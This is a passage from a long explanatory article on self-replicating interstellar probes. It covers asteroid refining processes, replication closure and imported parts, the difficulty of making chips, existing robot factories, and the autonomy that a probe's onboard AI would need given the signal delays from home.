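Asteroid iron is plentiful but not in a convenient form. Trigo-Rodríguez, Grèbol-Tomàs and colleagues (2025) explain in *Assessing the metal and rare earth element mining potential of undifferentiated asteroids* that asteroids altered by water often contain oxidised metals, while drier ones should have kept most of their metals in native form. They cite an estimate that metallic iron makes up about 16% of the weight of H chondrites, a group of stony meteorites.

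A factory would therefore use two kinds of asteroid, a carbonaceous (C-type) one for water and carbon and a drier one for metal. In *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, Ellery (2022) proposes getting metal from a rare type of asteroid that he takes to be half silicate and half iron-nickel alloy, and carbon, salts and hydrogen from a C-type. Hauling material between the two would take propellant and time.

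### From loose rock to pure material

The energy figures in the next table are rough estimates from the chemistry and from industry on Earth, because nobody has measured them on an asteroid.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Energy | Done in space? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prospecting | Images, spectra, small samples | A choice of site | A few kilowatts for months | Yes, at a few asteroids |
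| Anchoring and digging | Loose or solid ground | Broken rock | Under 1 kWh per tonne if the ground is loose | Only for samples |
| Crushing and sorting | Broken rock | Piles richer in metal, sulphide or clay | About 15 kWh per tonne of hard rock | No |
| Baking | Clay-rich rock | Water, carbon gases and dry rock | About 300 kWh per tonne | Only in small instruments |
| Melting | Dry rock | Glass or molten oxides | About 450 kWh per tonne | Only tiny samples |
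| Removing oxygen | Oxides | Metal, silicon and oxygen | At least 2 kWh per kg of iron, 9 per kg of aluminium or silicon | Not from rock |
| Waste disposal | Leftover rock and heat | Tiles, shielding or tailings | Little, apart from transport | No |

Prospecting from orbit gives only a rough idea of what an asteroid is made of. According to *The science from asteroid sample return missions* (2026), an early reading of Bennu's spectrum suggested a match with the CM chondrites, a different group of meteorites from the one the OSIRIS-REx sample later pointed to. A factory would need to analyse samples before choosing where to dig.

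Digging is awkward because the robot weighs almost nothing. On Bennu, which is about 480 metres across, a one-tonne robot weighs as much as 9 grams do on Earth. If it pressed a drill into the ground with a force equal to the weight of 10 kg on Earth, the reaction would lift it off, and within about two seconds it would be moving at 20 cm/s, fast enough to escape Bennu's gravity.

Anchors have a poor record. When the European lander Philae reached a comet in 2014, its harpoons failed to fire and it bounced for almost two hours. OSIRIS-REx's sampling arm sank about half a metre into Bennu's loose surface, so even a working harpoon might not hold there. Ellery suggests a drill modelled on the egg-laying organ of the wood wasp. One half grips the sides of the hole while the other digs, and then they swap. The drill still needs something to hold it down at the start. NASA's experimental lunar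 excavator RASSOR has digging drums that turn in opposite directions, so their forces largely cancel, but it has dug only on Earth.

Baking the rock releases water and gases. A tonne of Ryugu rock would yield about 92 kg of water if all its hydrogen were in water, but some is in organic matter. Jensen proposes cooling the gases in stages, so that water condenses first, then carbon dioxide at −78°C and methane at −161°C. Condensing gases on cold surfaces works without gravity.

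To purify native metal, Ellery would use the carbonyl process. Carbon monoxide combines with nickel at about 55°C and ordinary pressure, and with iron at about 175°C and 100 times that pressure. The resulting compounds vaporise easily, and heating the vapour leaves pure metal and frees the carbon monoxide for reuse. Refineries on Earth have purified nickel this way for more than a century. Each tonne of iron needs 2.5 tonnes of carbon monoxide, so a 1% leak would lose 11 kg of carbon per tonne of iron. The lost carbon is easy to replace at an asteroid like Ryugu, but a stony asteroid has much less carbon.

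Oxidised metals need a different method, the FFC process. Ellery describes placing a block of oxide powder in molten calcium chloride at 900–1,000°C. An electric current draws out the oxygen, which leaves at a carbon electrode as carbon monoxide or dioxide, and metal powder remains. The process doesn't use up the salt, but a tonne of calcium chloride contains as much chlorine as about 820 tonnes of Ryugu rock, so the factory would have to bring its first supply or collect it slowly, and then avoid losing it. For silicon, Ellery would react a common magnesium silicate with methane at 1,600°C, but computer chips need far purer silicon than a furnace produces.

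Waste is harder to control on an asteroid than on Earth. A grain that leaves Bennu's surface at 10 cm/s takes about an hour to come down, so careless digging would surround the factory with dust. Jensen avoids most of the waste by melting the leftover oxides into rods and tiles for building. In Ellery's scheme, the main leftovers are clays. Furnaces also produce waste heat, and the factory needs large radiators because there is no air or water to carry that heat away.

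### Rock for one tonne of copper

Extracting a scarce element such as copper means processing a lot of rock. The Ryugu samples contain 126 grams of copper per tonne, so one tonne of copper takes 7,900 tonnes of rock at perfect recovery, or 15,900 tonnes if half is lost. At Ryugu's density, 7,900 tonnes would fill a ball about 23 metres across. A typical copper mine on Earth needs about 200 tonnes of ore per tonne of copper, because hot water moving through the crust has already concentrated the metal.

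Sorting would help, because copper tends to collect in sulphides. But even if all of Ryugu's copper were in its iron sulphides, and a machine could separate them perfectly, the roughly 1,200 tonnes of concentrate would contain only 0.08% copper, far less than ordinary ore.

Melting 7,900 tonnes of asteroid rock would take about 3.6 million kWh, an average of 400 kilowatts over a year. In the asteroid belt, at 2.7 AU from the Sun, a perfect square mirror 47 metres on a side could supply that power. The rock also contains about 1,600 tonnes of iron, 360 tonnes of carbon and 94 tonnes of nickel, so it would make sense to treat copper as a by-product.

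The scarcity of an element doesn't by itself stop a factory from copying itself. If copper made up 1% of a 500-tonne factory, a copy would need 5 tonnes of it, which the factory could extract from about 40,000 tonnes of rock. Over a build time of 500 years, it would have to mine only about 220 kg of rock a day. Even for probes travelling at 0.01c, where build time matters most, mining that much rock need not slow the settlement front.

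The factory could also do without copper. Ellery leaves it off his list of materials and uses aluminium, nickel or an iron-nickel-cobalt alloy for wiring. A tonne of aluminium takes only 110 tonnes of Ryugu rock. But his list includes tungsten for vacuum tubes, and CI chondrites contain only about 0.1 grams of tungsten per tonne, so one kilogram would take about 10,000 tonnes of rock.

### A metallurgist's objections

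Marinko has doubts about machines ageing during the flight, but he thinks the factory is a harder problem. "Mining is the easy part", he says, and the difficulties start with beneficiation, which means concentrating the useful minerals in raw rock before smelting. On Earth, gravity makes heavy grains sink, water and froth carry light ones away, and air feeds the fires. An asteroid has no air or liquid water and almost no gravity. Magnets and electric fields could in principle sort grains there, but nobody has shown this at industrial scale, and both methods work poorly on fine, clinging, electrically charged dust. The Bennu material in *Abundant ammonia and nitrogen-rich soluble organic matter* was mostly grains smaller than half a millimetre, many of them under a tenth of a millimetre, so mining there might require less crushing but make sorting harder.

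His other objection concerns furnaces. A furnace needs a lining that survives molten metal, and making the lining takes a furnace. Smelting also consumes carbon or hydrogen and other chemicals, which a factory on an asteroid would have to recover and reuse almost completely. Marinko knows of no study that works through all this as a process flowsheet, which would trace every material through every step. He asks for one that goes from chondrite rock to finished iron parts. (He also doubts that a factory could make its own chips, which is a question of closure.)

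### What the replies rest on

Readers of Marinko's essay on Centauri Dreams offered several replies, a few of which linked to reports of laboratory work. None of that work involved refining asteroid rock, but more relevant experiments support some of the replies.

One reader suggested collecting native nickel-iron with magnets. Iron meteorites show that this metal exists, and using it avoids removing oxygen, the step that uses the most energy. But Bennu and Ryugu contain hardly any native metal, so this works only at the drier asteroids, which are a minority. Trigo-Rodríguez and colleagues add that impacts have welded many grains together, which makes even loose surface material harder to separate into metal and rock than it looks.

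Another reader proposed putting the equipment on a carousel. The physics is sound, since a drum with a radius of 2 metres, turning 21 times a minute, produces about the Earth's gravity at its rim. Water baked out of the rock could then carry minerals through the drum in a closed loop. Small centrifuges have run on the International Space Station for biology experiments, but none has sorted ore.

Carbon compounds are the best-supported reply, because laboratories have measured them in both returned samples. Bennu also contains ammonia. A factory could in principle make plastics and wire insulation from the carbon compounds, as several readers suggested, but nobody has yet done this with asteroid material.

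Concentrated sunlight can melt rock, which solves part of the furnace problem. One reader thought that melting in space might not need a furnace lining. Levitation furnaces on the space station already use electric or magnetic fields to melt metals and oxides without a container, but the samples are only millimetres across. For larger batches, a factory could keep the outer layer of rock solid so that it holds the molten rock inside.

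A factory could also bring its first furnace lining from home and make replacements from asteroid rock. Steelmakers on Earth wear out roughly 10 to 15 kg of lining per tonne of steel, and magnesia is a standard lining material. A tonne of Ryugu rock contains 200 kg of iron and enough magnesium for about 180 kg of magnesia, so the raw material is abundant. Whether robots can purify it and fire the bricks is still an open question.

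Ellery's process chains come closest to the flowsheet that Marinko wants. They specify reactions, temperatures and recycling routes, but they don't show that a whole plant works with real losses. Experiments by Ellery's group have mostly dealt with manufacturing. The group has printed most of an electric motor and used a lens to melt aluminium alloy directly onto silicone plastic, but neither experiment started from asteroid rock.

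Other groups have tested related processes on simulated lunar soil, which is mostly ground-up volcanic rock:

- **Metal and oxygen:** In 2020, a team at the University of Glasgow, with the company Metalysis, used the FFC process to remove 96% of the oxygen from simulated soil, leaving a powder of mixed metal alloys.
- **Oxygen in a vacuum:** In 2023, NASA engineers melted simulated soil with a laser in a vacuum chamber and extracted oxygen from it as carbon monoxide. The laser stood in for concentrated sunlight.
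- **Silicon:** In 2023, the space company Blue Origin announced that it had made solar cells from simulated soil, after separating iron, silicon and aluminium with an electric current.

The Glasgow test also supports Marinko, because only about a third of the oxygen came out as gas and most of the rest corroded the reactor. All three tests took place in Earth's gravity, which makes gas bubbles rise out of a melt. Near an asteroid, bubbles would tend to stay on the electrodes and block the current, so the equipment might have to spin.

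The clearest success beyond Earth is MOXIE, an instrument on NASA's Perseverance rover that made 122 grams of oxygen from Martian air between 2021 and 2023. Air needs no digging, crushing or sorting, so MOXIE avoided most of the steps Marinko worries about.

### Missions to real asteroids

China's Tianwen-2 reached the asteroid Kamo'oalewa in July 2026. The first close-up images showed a body about 20 metres across, according to International Business Times' *China's Tianwen-2 Probe Reaches Earth's Quasi-Moon Kamo'oalewa* (2026), while estimates from the ground had ranged from 40 to 100 metres. Researchers using the James Webb Space Telescope had estimated 18 metres. A miner relying on the ground estimates would have found an eighth of the expected rock at best and less than a hundredth at worst.

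Tianwen-2 took its first sample of the asteroid Kamo'oalewa on 5 December 2026. It hovered 30 metres up, matched the asteroid's rotation on its own, descended and gathered material with brushes and jets of gas (李, 2026, *China's Tianwen-2 probe conducts first asteroid sampling*). Kamo'oalewa is the smallest body anyone has sampled, and China is the third country to sample an asteroid. Before the attempt, the team on the ground spent months studying the asteroid's rotation and rehearsing descents. The probe may take more samples before it leaves in April 2027, and its capsule should reach Earth by the end of that year.

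The company AstroForge wants to mine asteroids for precious metals, but its early missions failed. In 2023, it launched a small satellite, Brokkr-1, to test refining in orbit, but never got the refinery running. Its first asteroid spacecraft, Odin, cost $3.5 million, according to The Space Review. AstroForge lost it to a communications failure about 24 hours after launch in February 2025.

The next attempt, DeepSpace-2, is a 200 kg spacecraft costing about $10 million. Aerospace America reports that AstroForge will choose one of about 28 asteroids that may be metallic, photograph it, and perhaps try to land on it or crash into it. According to AstroForge's *DEEPSPACE-2*, the payload is a camera, and later missions will carry mining hardware.

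AstroForge's home page gives both 2027 and the fourth quarter of 2026 as launch dates for DeepSpace-2. The later date is more believable because the spacecraft will share a rocket with the lunar lander IM-3, which NASA's schedule lists for early 2027 (Jspace News, *Intuitive Machines revenue rises to $269 million in Q3*, 2026). AstroForge also plans a separate test of spacecraft autonomy, Autonomy-1, for 2027. Karman+, which wants to mine asteroids for water, plans its first mission for 2027 at the earliest.

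### Mining at an unfamiliar star

Scientists studying the Solar System's asteroids have more than 70,000 meteorites to compare them with, and they still misjudged Kamo'oalewa's size and Bennu's type. A probe arriving at another star would have no such collection. Its makers might not know whether the star had an asteroid belt. Astronomers find belts around other stars by detecting the heat of their dust, and Ellery points out that this method would not detect the Sun's belt.

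The average chemistry should be easier to predict. *The variety and origin of materials accreted by Bennu's parent asteroid* reports that most of the elements in Bennu that vaporise only at high temperatures are within 5% of their proportions in the Sun. Ellery cites evidence that rocky planets in other systems also resemble their stars in proportions of iron, magnesium and silicon. The makers could therefore estimate from a star's spectrum what its asteroids contain on average. The spectrum can't show which asteroids have native metal, which have water, or which are loose heaps of rubble, since that depends on each one's history. The probe would have to send scouts to several asteroids and test samples before it unpacked the factory.

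Solar furnaces would also be less practical around dim stars. Ellery expects asteroid belts to form near the snow line, the distance from a young star beyond which water freezes. By his formula, this is 2.7 AU for a star like the Sun and about 1.3 AU for Proxima Centauri. Proxima is so faint that a square metre at that distance receives only about 1.2 watts, compared with about 190 watts in the Sun's asteroid belt. The 47-metre mirror in the copper example would have to be almost 600 metres on a side. Asteroids closer to the star would get more light, but those that formed inside the snow line should contain little water.

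## Building a complete copy from local materials

After refining metal, glass, silicon and plastics, the factory has to turn them into every part of a new probe. The share of those parts that it can make itself is called its closure. If closure stays below 100%, the number of copies depends on a stock of imported parts, whether the probe arrived at 30 km/s or at 0.01c.

### What complete closure requires

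In the summer of 1980, a NASA team sketched a lunar factory that could copy itself. The study's report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), divides closure, the ability to build a complete copy, into matter, energy and information. The factory must handle materials in every way its own construction requires, generate enough power and control the whole process. It must also make enough of every part, fast enough to finish on time.

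A factory can get any element in the local rock if it digs enough. The amount is

rock per kg of product = element's share of the product ÷ (its share of the rock × fraction recovered)

Suppose a factory is 79% iron, 20% aluminium and 1% copper, and recovers 93% of each element, as the NASA team assumed. With rock like Ryugu's, each kilogram of factory takes about 4 kg of rock for the iron, 24 kg for the aluminium and 85 kg for the copper. Processing 24 kg of rock supplies all the iron and aluminium and some of the copper, which is a closure of 99.3%. Supplying the last 0.7% raises the total to 85 kg, about three and a half times as much rock.

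The NASA team found the same pattern in lunar soil. A factory made of 18 elements needed 45 kg of soil per kilogram of factory, while one made of 84 elements, in the proportions American industry uses, needed 2,984 kg. Yet every mixture they tried passed 90% closure with 14 kg or less. Freitas and Zachary (1981) concluded that it may be cheaper to import the last 5 to 10% from Earth.

Parts are harder to count than elements, because a machine that makes a missing part has parts of its own. If each kind of part calls for r new kinds on average, the full list is

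total kinds of part = original kinds ÷ (1 − r)

A design with 1,000 kinds of part grows to 2,000 if r is 0.5 and to 10,000 if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the list of parts never ends. Freitas and Gilbreath cite a correct argument that it must end, since all existing machines together contain a finite number of kinds of part, but the list could still be enormous. The only set of machines known to make all its own parts is all of Earth's industry, with the help of billions of people. Freitas and Gilbreath acknowledge that the size of the smallest self-sufficient "machine economy" is unknown.

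Energy looks easier to supply. Freitas and Zachary estimate that a 100-tonne factory needs about 1.7 megawatts to make its own mass in a year, or roughly 150 kWh per kilogram. In the Sun's asteroid belt, 20%-efficient solar panels would need to cover a square about 210 metres on a side to supply this power. The factory must also make a second array of that size for its copy.

Information includes both the plans and the control of the work. The plans for the lunar factory came to 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which now fit on a cheap memory card. Control is more difficult. People on Earth could remotely handle what the lunar factory couldn't do itself, but a factory at another star would have to work without their help.

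### How long a store of imported parts lasts

The number of copies that a store of vitamins (parts that must come from home) allows is

copies = mass of the store ÷ (mass of one copy × (1 − closure))

At 96% closure, a 100-tonne system needs 4 tonnes of vitamins for each copy, so a 100-tonne store of them is enough for 25 copies. The last column of the table assumes that every factory builds two daughters and none are lost.

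| Closure | Vitamins per 100-tonne copy | Copies from a 100-tonne store | Generation in which the store runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30 tonnes | 3 | 2nd |
| 90% | 10 tonnes | 10 | 3rd |
| 96% | 4 tonnes | 25 | 4th |
| 99% | 1 tonne | 100 | 6th |
| 99.9% | 0.1 tonnes | 1,000 | 9th |
| 100% | None | No limit | Never |

Freitas and Gilbreath mention closures of 90 to 96%, but these figures come from studies of space factories that made other products. Nobody has shown that a factory copying itself would reach the same level.

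Near Earth, 96% would still be very useful. Ellery's *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* assumes that landing a kilogram on the Moon costs $2 million, so a one-tonne seed factory costs $2 billion to deliver. If its copies need nothing from Earth, spreading that cost over a thousand of them brings it down to $2,000 per kilogram. At 96% closure, each kilogram of new factory contains 40 grams of vitamins, which cost $80,000 to deliver. That is still 25 times cheaper than launching everything.

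Having to import the same 4% would stop replication between stars. A shipment over 10 light-years takes 1,000 years at 0.01c and 100,000 years at 30 km/s. The home system would also have to send one for every new factory, which would defeat the purpose of self-replication.

The alternative is to carry a store of vitamins, but the probes can't replenish it as they multiply. A store ten times as large would last only about three more generations. If each factory instead launched a single daughter and passed on what was left, 25 copies would reach at most 250 light-years from home. The last parts would be about 37,500 years old if the probes travelled at 0.01c and each copy took 500 years to build, or 2.5 million years old at 30 km/s. Vitamins are also lost with every probe that fails, so if only one in five arrives and replicates, a store for 25 copies yields about five working factories.

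### Four designs and a manufacturing programme

Most proposals since 1980 either aim for complete closure or are designed to work without it. In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) propose starting a lunar industry with simple machines and improving it step by step. In *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, Borgue and Hein (2020) design a small probe that copies only part of itself.

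| Design | Starting mass | Closure | Build time | Imports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's lunar factory | 100 tonnes | 100% as the goal, 90–95% as a cheaper option | 1 year, after a year of setting up | Possibly chips, ball bearings and precision instruments |
| Freitas's probe | 443 tonnes | 100% | 1,000 years for the first copy, 500 for each one after it | None |
| Metzger and colleagues' lunar industry | 7.7 tonnes at first, 12 to 41 in total | Rises to 100% over six generations | About 20 years | Robots and electronics at first, later only chips |
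| Borgue and Hein's probe | 70 kg | About 70% | Not given | Chips, solar cells, sensors, wiring and optics |
| Ellery's printed machines | 1 tonne in a cost example | Close to 100% as the goal | Not given | As little as possible |

NASA's seed factory would take a year to set up. Robots would melt lunar soil into basalt slabs for a round platform about 120 metres across, and cover it with a roof of solar cells. Other robots would dig a ring-shaped pit around the platform and bring in soil, which would be chemically processed and made into parts for assembly. By the tenth working year, simple doubling would raise output to 51,200 tonnes a year. If all the machines worked together on each new unit, output would by then pass a million tonnes a year.

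Freitas and Zachary chose the one-year build time as a trial value, then estimated what machinery it would require. Their design therefore suggests how much a one-year replicator might weigh, but it doesn't show that anyone could build one. They call their figures crude estimates.

Freitas allows far more time. His 443-tonne seed lands on a small moon of a gas giant and grows for 500 years into a factory of 346,000 tonnes. The factory then spends another 500 years building the first new probe. Without this growth, the original machines would need about 390,000 years to build the probe.

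The programme is slow partly because the probe is so large. It cruises at 0.12c and weighs 560,000 tonnes without fuel, including about 64,000 tonnes of molybdenum. Molybdenum is so scarce that two-thirds of the rock the factory digs is dug to obtain it. A slower probe could be much lighter. Freitas's seed doubles in mass about every 52 years. At that rate, it could add 1,000 tonnes in about 90 years, which might be enough for a probe that cruises at 0.01c or less. Gathering the fuel might take longer than that.

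Borgue and Hein's probe is about the size of a large suitcase, apart from its solar panels. A robotic arm collects metal powder and organic material from asteroids, and a 5 kg printer shapes the mixture into parts. Heating then turns the parts into solid metal, and the arm assembles the copy. The printer and arm can reproduce 47 kg of the probe's 70 kg, and the other 23 kg must come from Earth.

Most of those 47 kg are mining and printing equipment. A conventional probe without that equipment would weigh about 25 kg, so each copy saves only about 2 kg of launch mass. Borgue and Hein calculate that their probe becomes cheaper to launch than separate conventional probes after about 17 copies. Raising closure to 75% cuts that to seven. They limit the probe to the Solar System because it runs on sunlight and could not collect enough nuclear fuel from asteroids.

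Ellery's programme begins with the parts that 3D printers can't yet make. The RepRap, an open-source printer, can print its own plastic parts but not its metal rods, motors, electronics or sensors. Ellery considers the motor the most important of these because lathes, drills, pumps and robot arms are all arrangements of motors. His group's first printed motor used wires that shrink when heated, but its rough plastic parts rubbed together. A metal version worked, turning about once a second.

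The group then switched to ordinary electromagnetic motors. By 2022, it had a printed prototype with wound coils, but Ellery acknowledges that people still did much of the assembly. Printing a motor is also only one step towards printing another printer. Ellery's claim that nearly everything else follows from motors and electronics is plausible for moving machinery, but furnaces, chemical plants and lenses pose separate difficulties.

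### Why computer chips are the hardest part

Marinko, the metallurgist who questioned asteroid refining, also doubts that a probe could make its own chips. Most of the designs avoid the problem. Borgue and Hein import chips, Ellery replaces them, and Metzger and colleagues leave chipmaking until late.

Freitas included chip-making in his design. From the productivity of factories at the time, he estimated that the same robots would take about 1,600 times as long to make a kilogram of microelectronics as a kilogram of ordinary parts. The robots that make electronics would have weighed about 700 tonnes, more than the whole seed, so he planned to have ordinary robots multiply for 267 years and then rebuild them to make electronics. He scaled up his estimate of the electronics needed from the heavy computers of the 1970s. A modern factory would need far fewer tonnes, but each kilogram would still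 be slow to make.

A chip begins as silicon with no more than about one foreign atom in a billion. A factory grows this silicon into a single crystal, slices it into wafers and polishes them. It then coats a wafer with a light-sensitive film, projects a pattern onto it, etches the pattern into the surface, adds small amounts of other elements and heats the wafer. It repeats steps like these to build up the circuit. An advanced chip takes about a thousand steps over roughly three months, and the work requires extremely pure water, filtered air, and many special gases and acids.

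Ellery rules out a chip plant for a replicator, estimating that one costs about $10 billion and uses about 30 different physical and chemical processes. The most advanced plants now cost at least twice as much. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that produce their finest patterns. Each machine weighs about 180 tonnes, almost twice as much as NASA's entire seed factory, and has more than 100,000 parts.

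A probe needs few chips, but making ten chips a year takes nearly as many processes as making ten million. Each process needs its own machine, and these machines contain lenses, vacuum pumps, lasers and chips, which the factory must also make.

Cruder chips are easier to make. Japan's Minimal Fab project has developed chip-making machines only 30 cm wide, which process half-inch wafers without a clean room. They make features about a micrometre in size, comparable to those on 1980s chips. In 2021, the American student Sam Zeloof made a chip with about 1,200 transistors in a garage. But Zeloof and the Minimal Fab both rely on wafers, chemicals and electronics from other factories.

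The next table compares four options with an AI chip from 2022, which can do about 10^15 simple operations a second. The comparison is rough because the operations differ.

| Option | Example | Operations per second | Number needed to match one AI chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry modern chips | AI chip from 2022 | 10^15 | 1 |
| Make micrometre-scale chips | Intel neural-network chip from 1989 | 2 billion | 500,000 |
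| Make thin-film circuits | Flexible Arm processor from 2021 | About 29,000 | 34 billion |
| Make vacuum tubes | ENIAC computer from 1945 | 5,000 | 200 billion |

Carrying chips sacrifices no computing power and adds little mass. The silicon in one AI chip and its memory weighs about 3 grams, without the packaging. If each probe needed a thousand such chips, a tonne would be enough for more than 300 copies. But if every factory built two daughters, the supply would run out in the eighth generation. Long before that, age and radiation might ruin the chips, especially on the longer flights at 30 km/s.

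Chips with micrometre-scale features could control motors and furnaces well enough, but running a large AI model on them would be cumbersome. Memory is as much of a problem as speed. Storing one terabyte would take 8 million of the one-megabit memory chips common in the late 1980s.

Thin-film circuits on plastic are simpler but far slower. Ellery rejects the organic versions because they are unstable and their ingredients would be hard to make from lunar material. The flexible Arm processor in the table uses a metal oxide instead, but the oxide contains indium and gallium, which are scarce in asteroids. Making the processor still takes several of the steps used in an ordinary chip plant.

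Vacuum tubes need only a few materials, mainly tungsten, nickel, glass and an alloy called Kovar. Used as in ENIAC, they would be hopeless for AI, because matching one modern chip would take about 1,500 times as much power as humanity uses. Ellery instead proposes analogue neural networks, in which the strength of a current represents a number and a resistor multiplies it. If each connection took a printed resistor weighing one milligram, a network with 100 billion connections would contain 100 tonnes of resistors, and the factory would have to print about six a second to finish in 500 years. The network would be heavy and slow to build, but not absurdly so. As of 2022, however, Ellery's group had not printed any part of a vacuum tube.

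A sensible compromise would be to use carried chips for the AI and locally made electronics for everything simpler. A store of vitamins (parts the robots can't make locally) would then last much longer, but robots meant to replicate indefinitely would still need a chip plant.

### Starting simple and adding capability

A complete replicator has to arrive with machines that can already make one another. Metzger and colleagues would avoid this by landing a set of machines that cannot copy itself. The set weighs 7.7 tonnes and contains five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a solar-cell maker, eight 3D printers, three humanoid assembly robots and a power station. Each hour, the machines turn 20 kg of lunar soil into 4 kg of parts.

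The second generation is cruder than the first. Its poor alloys make each machine two and a half times as heavy as the original, although the set produces more. Later generations add plastics, better metals and simple electrical components. The third makes circuit boards but imports the chips for them. The fourth builds dust-free laboratories and machines for printing chip patterns, and the fifth makes chips. By the sixth, the industry needs nothing from Earth.

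In the slower version of the plan, Earth sends 12 tonnes in total, and the industry grows to 156 tonnes with 60 robots. In the faster version, Earth sends 41 tonnes, and the industry can reach 40,000 tonnes with 100,000 robots. If the industry could never make its own chips, the mass of imports would grow exponentially along with it.

The plan suits an interstellar probe in that the seed factory doesn't need complete closure, as long as the industry that grows from it reaches closure before launching a daughter probe. That industry can then supply each daughter with everything a new seed needs, including the chips for the early stages.

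But a probe would have to bring all 12 to 41 tonnes at the start, since nothing more would arrive. It would also need an AI to replace the people on Earth who control the first lunar robots remotely with a delay of about 2.5 seconds.

Replication speed is less of a concern. Metzger and colleagues assume that each printer makes 0.5 kg of parts an hour, while commercial models at the time printed 0.10 to 0.15 kg. At the lower rate, a generation could take ten years instead of two. Six such generations would take 60 years, much less than a 1,000-year flight at 0.01c.

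Chips are again the weakest part of the plan. The model includes targets for the share of electronics made locally, from 90% in the third generation to 100% in the sixth, but no design for a chip plant. The whole 156-tonne industry would weigh less than one of ASML's most advanced machines, so it could make only crude chips at first. Metzger and colleagues accept this but expect later generations to catch up with Earth.

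### What machines have built so far

The NASA team proposed testing self-replication on Earth in four steps:

1. A robot assembles a copy of itself from supplied parts, and the copy does the same.
2. It also assembles other products.
3. It receives only metal bars, sheets and ingots, and has to make the parts.
4. It starts from ore or soil.

Laboratories have built simple self-replicating robots. In 2005, researchers at Cornell University demonstrated a robot made of four identical cubes that built a copy of itself from more cubes in about two and a half minutes. Each cube came with its motor and electronics already inside, so the robot did none of the difficult manufacturing.

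Industry has gone further with larger machines. Freitas and Zachary describe how the Japanese company Fanuc planned in 1980 to open a plant where robots would make other robots, with only 100 people supervising. Since 2001, Fanuc's robots have built about 50 robots a day, and they can work unattended for up to 30 days. In 2025, the American company Figure announced a factory to build up to 12,000 humanoid robots a year, and planned to use its own robots there.

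These factories do much of the assembly and shape some of the metal parts, but they buy chips, bearings, magnets and refined metal from thousands of other companies. People design, install and repair the production lines. No robot factory starts from ore, so the fourth step remains untested.

Manufacturing in orbit is at a much earlier stage. Astronauts first used a plastic 3D printer on the International Space Station in 2014, and a permanent one followed in 2016. In 2024, a printer that Airbus built for the European Space Agency made the station's first metal part, from stainless-steel wire. Other equipment on the station has drawn kilometres of optical fibre. The company Varda has brought back drug crystals grown in its capsules. In late 2025, the British company Space Forge tested a furnace in orbit that it hopes to use to grow semiconductor crystals.

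All these experiments used material launched from Earth, and none produced a machine that makes other machines. The closest approach to asteroid manufacturing took place on Earth in 2016, when the company Planetary Resources had an object 3D-printed from powdered meteorite metal, according to Borgue and Hein.

### A million robots and a gigawatt

In 2026, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said that about a million of its Optimus humanoid robots and a gigawatt of solar power would form a self-replicating system.

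The power seems adequate. A gigawatt would give each of the million robots one kilowatt. If each robot used 300 watts on average, 700 megawatts would be left for industry. At the NASA design's energy use per tonne, that could produce about 41,000 tonnes of machinery a year. The robots, at 60 kg each, would weigh 60,000 tonnes in total. In the asteroid belt, panels for a gigawatt would cover about 26 square kilometres and might weigh 26,000 tonnes. Collecting the energy to build a second set of robots and panels would therefore take about two years.

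A million robots working around the clock at human speed would do as much work as nearly 5 million full-time workers, about as many as Sweden has. But Sweden imports its advanced chips, and even Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips, buys the machines that print them from the Netherlands. Countries trade because it is cheaper, so a million robots might still be enough, but no existing economy of that size shows that they would be. The robots would also need mines, refineries, chemical works and chip plants, and the system would have to copy these as well as the robots.

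It makes more sense for a slow probe to build up to a million robots than to carry them. The robots alone would weigh 120 times as much as a 500-tonne seed factory. Sixty robots, the number in Metzger and colleagues' smaller industry, would become almost a million after 14 doublings. If each robot needed 3 grams of advanced chips, the workforce would need only 3 tonnes of them, which a probe could bring from home. The factory would then have to make another 3 tonnes before it could send out a daughter probe with the same supply.

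## What the AI in charge would have to do, and what AI can do now

When a machine breaks down in a mine or factory on Earth, people fix it, and they can call the manufacturer or order a part. A factory at another star would have only its own AI and robots to make repairs, because radio travels at the speed of light and an answer from Earth would take years.

### Why help from home comes too late

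Engineers on Earth can send a question to a robot on the Moon and get an answer in under three seconds. The same exchange takes 6 to 45 minutes with a robot on Mars and about two days with Voyager 1. It would take 8.5 years with a probe at Proxima Centauri and 20 years with one at a star 10 light-years away, no matter how fast the probe traveled to get there.

If each question depended on the previous answer, the AI running a factory 10 light-years from home could ask 25 questions during a 500-year build. Later factories wouldn't get answers any faster, because even their nearest neighbours would be one interstellar hop away.

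*Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (Hein and Baxter, 2018; quoted at length in Centauri Dreams' *Future AI*, 2019) suggests updating a probe's AI by radio if AI keeps improving in the Solar System. This would help the slowest probes most, since one that cruises at 30 km/s would otherwise arrive with software 100,000 years old. A one-terabyte AI model would take about 250 years to receive at 1,000 bits a second, or three months at a million bits a second. But the new model would have to run on the old computer, and the probe would need a large antenna to receive it. The original AI would therefore have to manage alone during the arrival and probably the first years of building.

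### The jobs from arrival to the next launch

| Job | Ability it needs | Time to decide | Would preset rules be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Measuring star positions and calculating engine burns | Months to years | Mostly |
| Choosing an asteroid or comet | Weighing incomplete evidence about size, contents and travel cost | Months to years | Partly |
| Prospecting | Interpreting samples and deciding what to test next | Days to months | Partly |
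| Adapting designs to local ores | Engineering design and experiments | Years | No |
| Running and repairing the factory | Fast control, skilled handling of objects, and finding the causes of faults | Seconds to months | Only for routine work |
| Testing copies | Finding hidden defects, including faults in the test equipment | Years | Partly |
| Choosing the next stars | Astronomy and long-range planning | Years | Partly |

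Adapting designs is the hardest of these jobs to plan in advance. Suppose the stored plans call for copper wire, but copper is so scarce in the local rock that the factory has to use aluminium instead. Aluminium wire needs about 1.6 times the cross-section to carry the same current with the same losses, so the windings no longer fit the motor. The AI has to enlarge the motor and its housing, then check every machine that uses the motor. Aluminium also forms an insulating layer of oxide, so the wires need a different kind of joint. A real factory might have to replace dozens of materials.

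The result is also hard to test because the voyage takes so long. The AI can run a new motor in the factory for ten years, but it can't wait to see whether the motor will start after sitting in the cold for 1,000 years on a trip at 0.01c, or 100,000 years at 30 km/s. It would need to predict slow failures from short tests, and it would never learn what happened to most of its probes in time to correct the design.

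### Hein and Baxter's four classes of AI probe

Hein and Baxter sort interstellar probes by what their AI can do:

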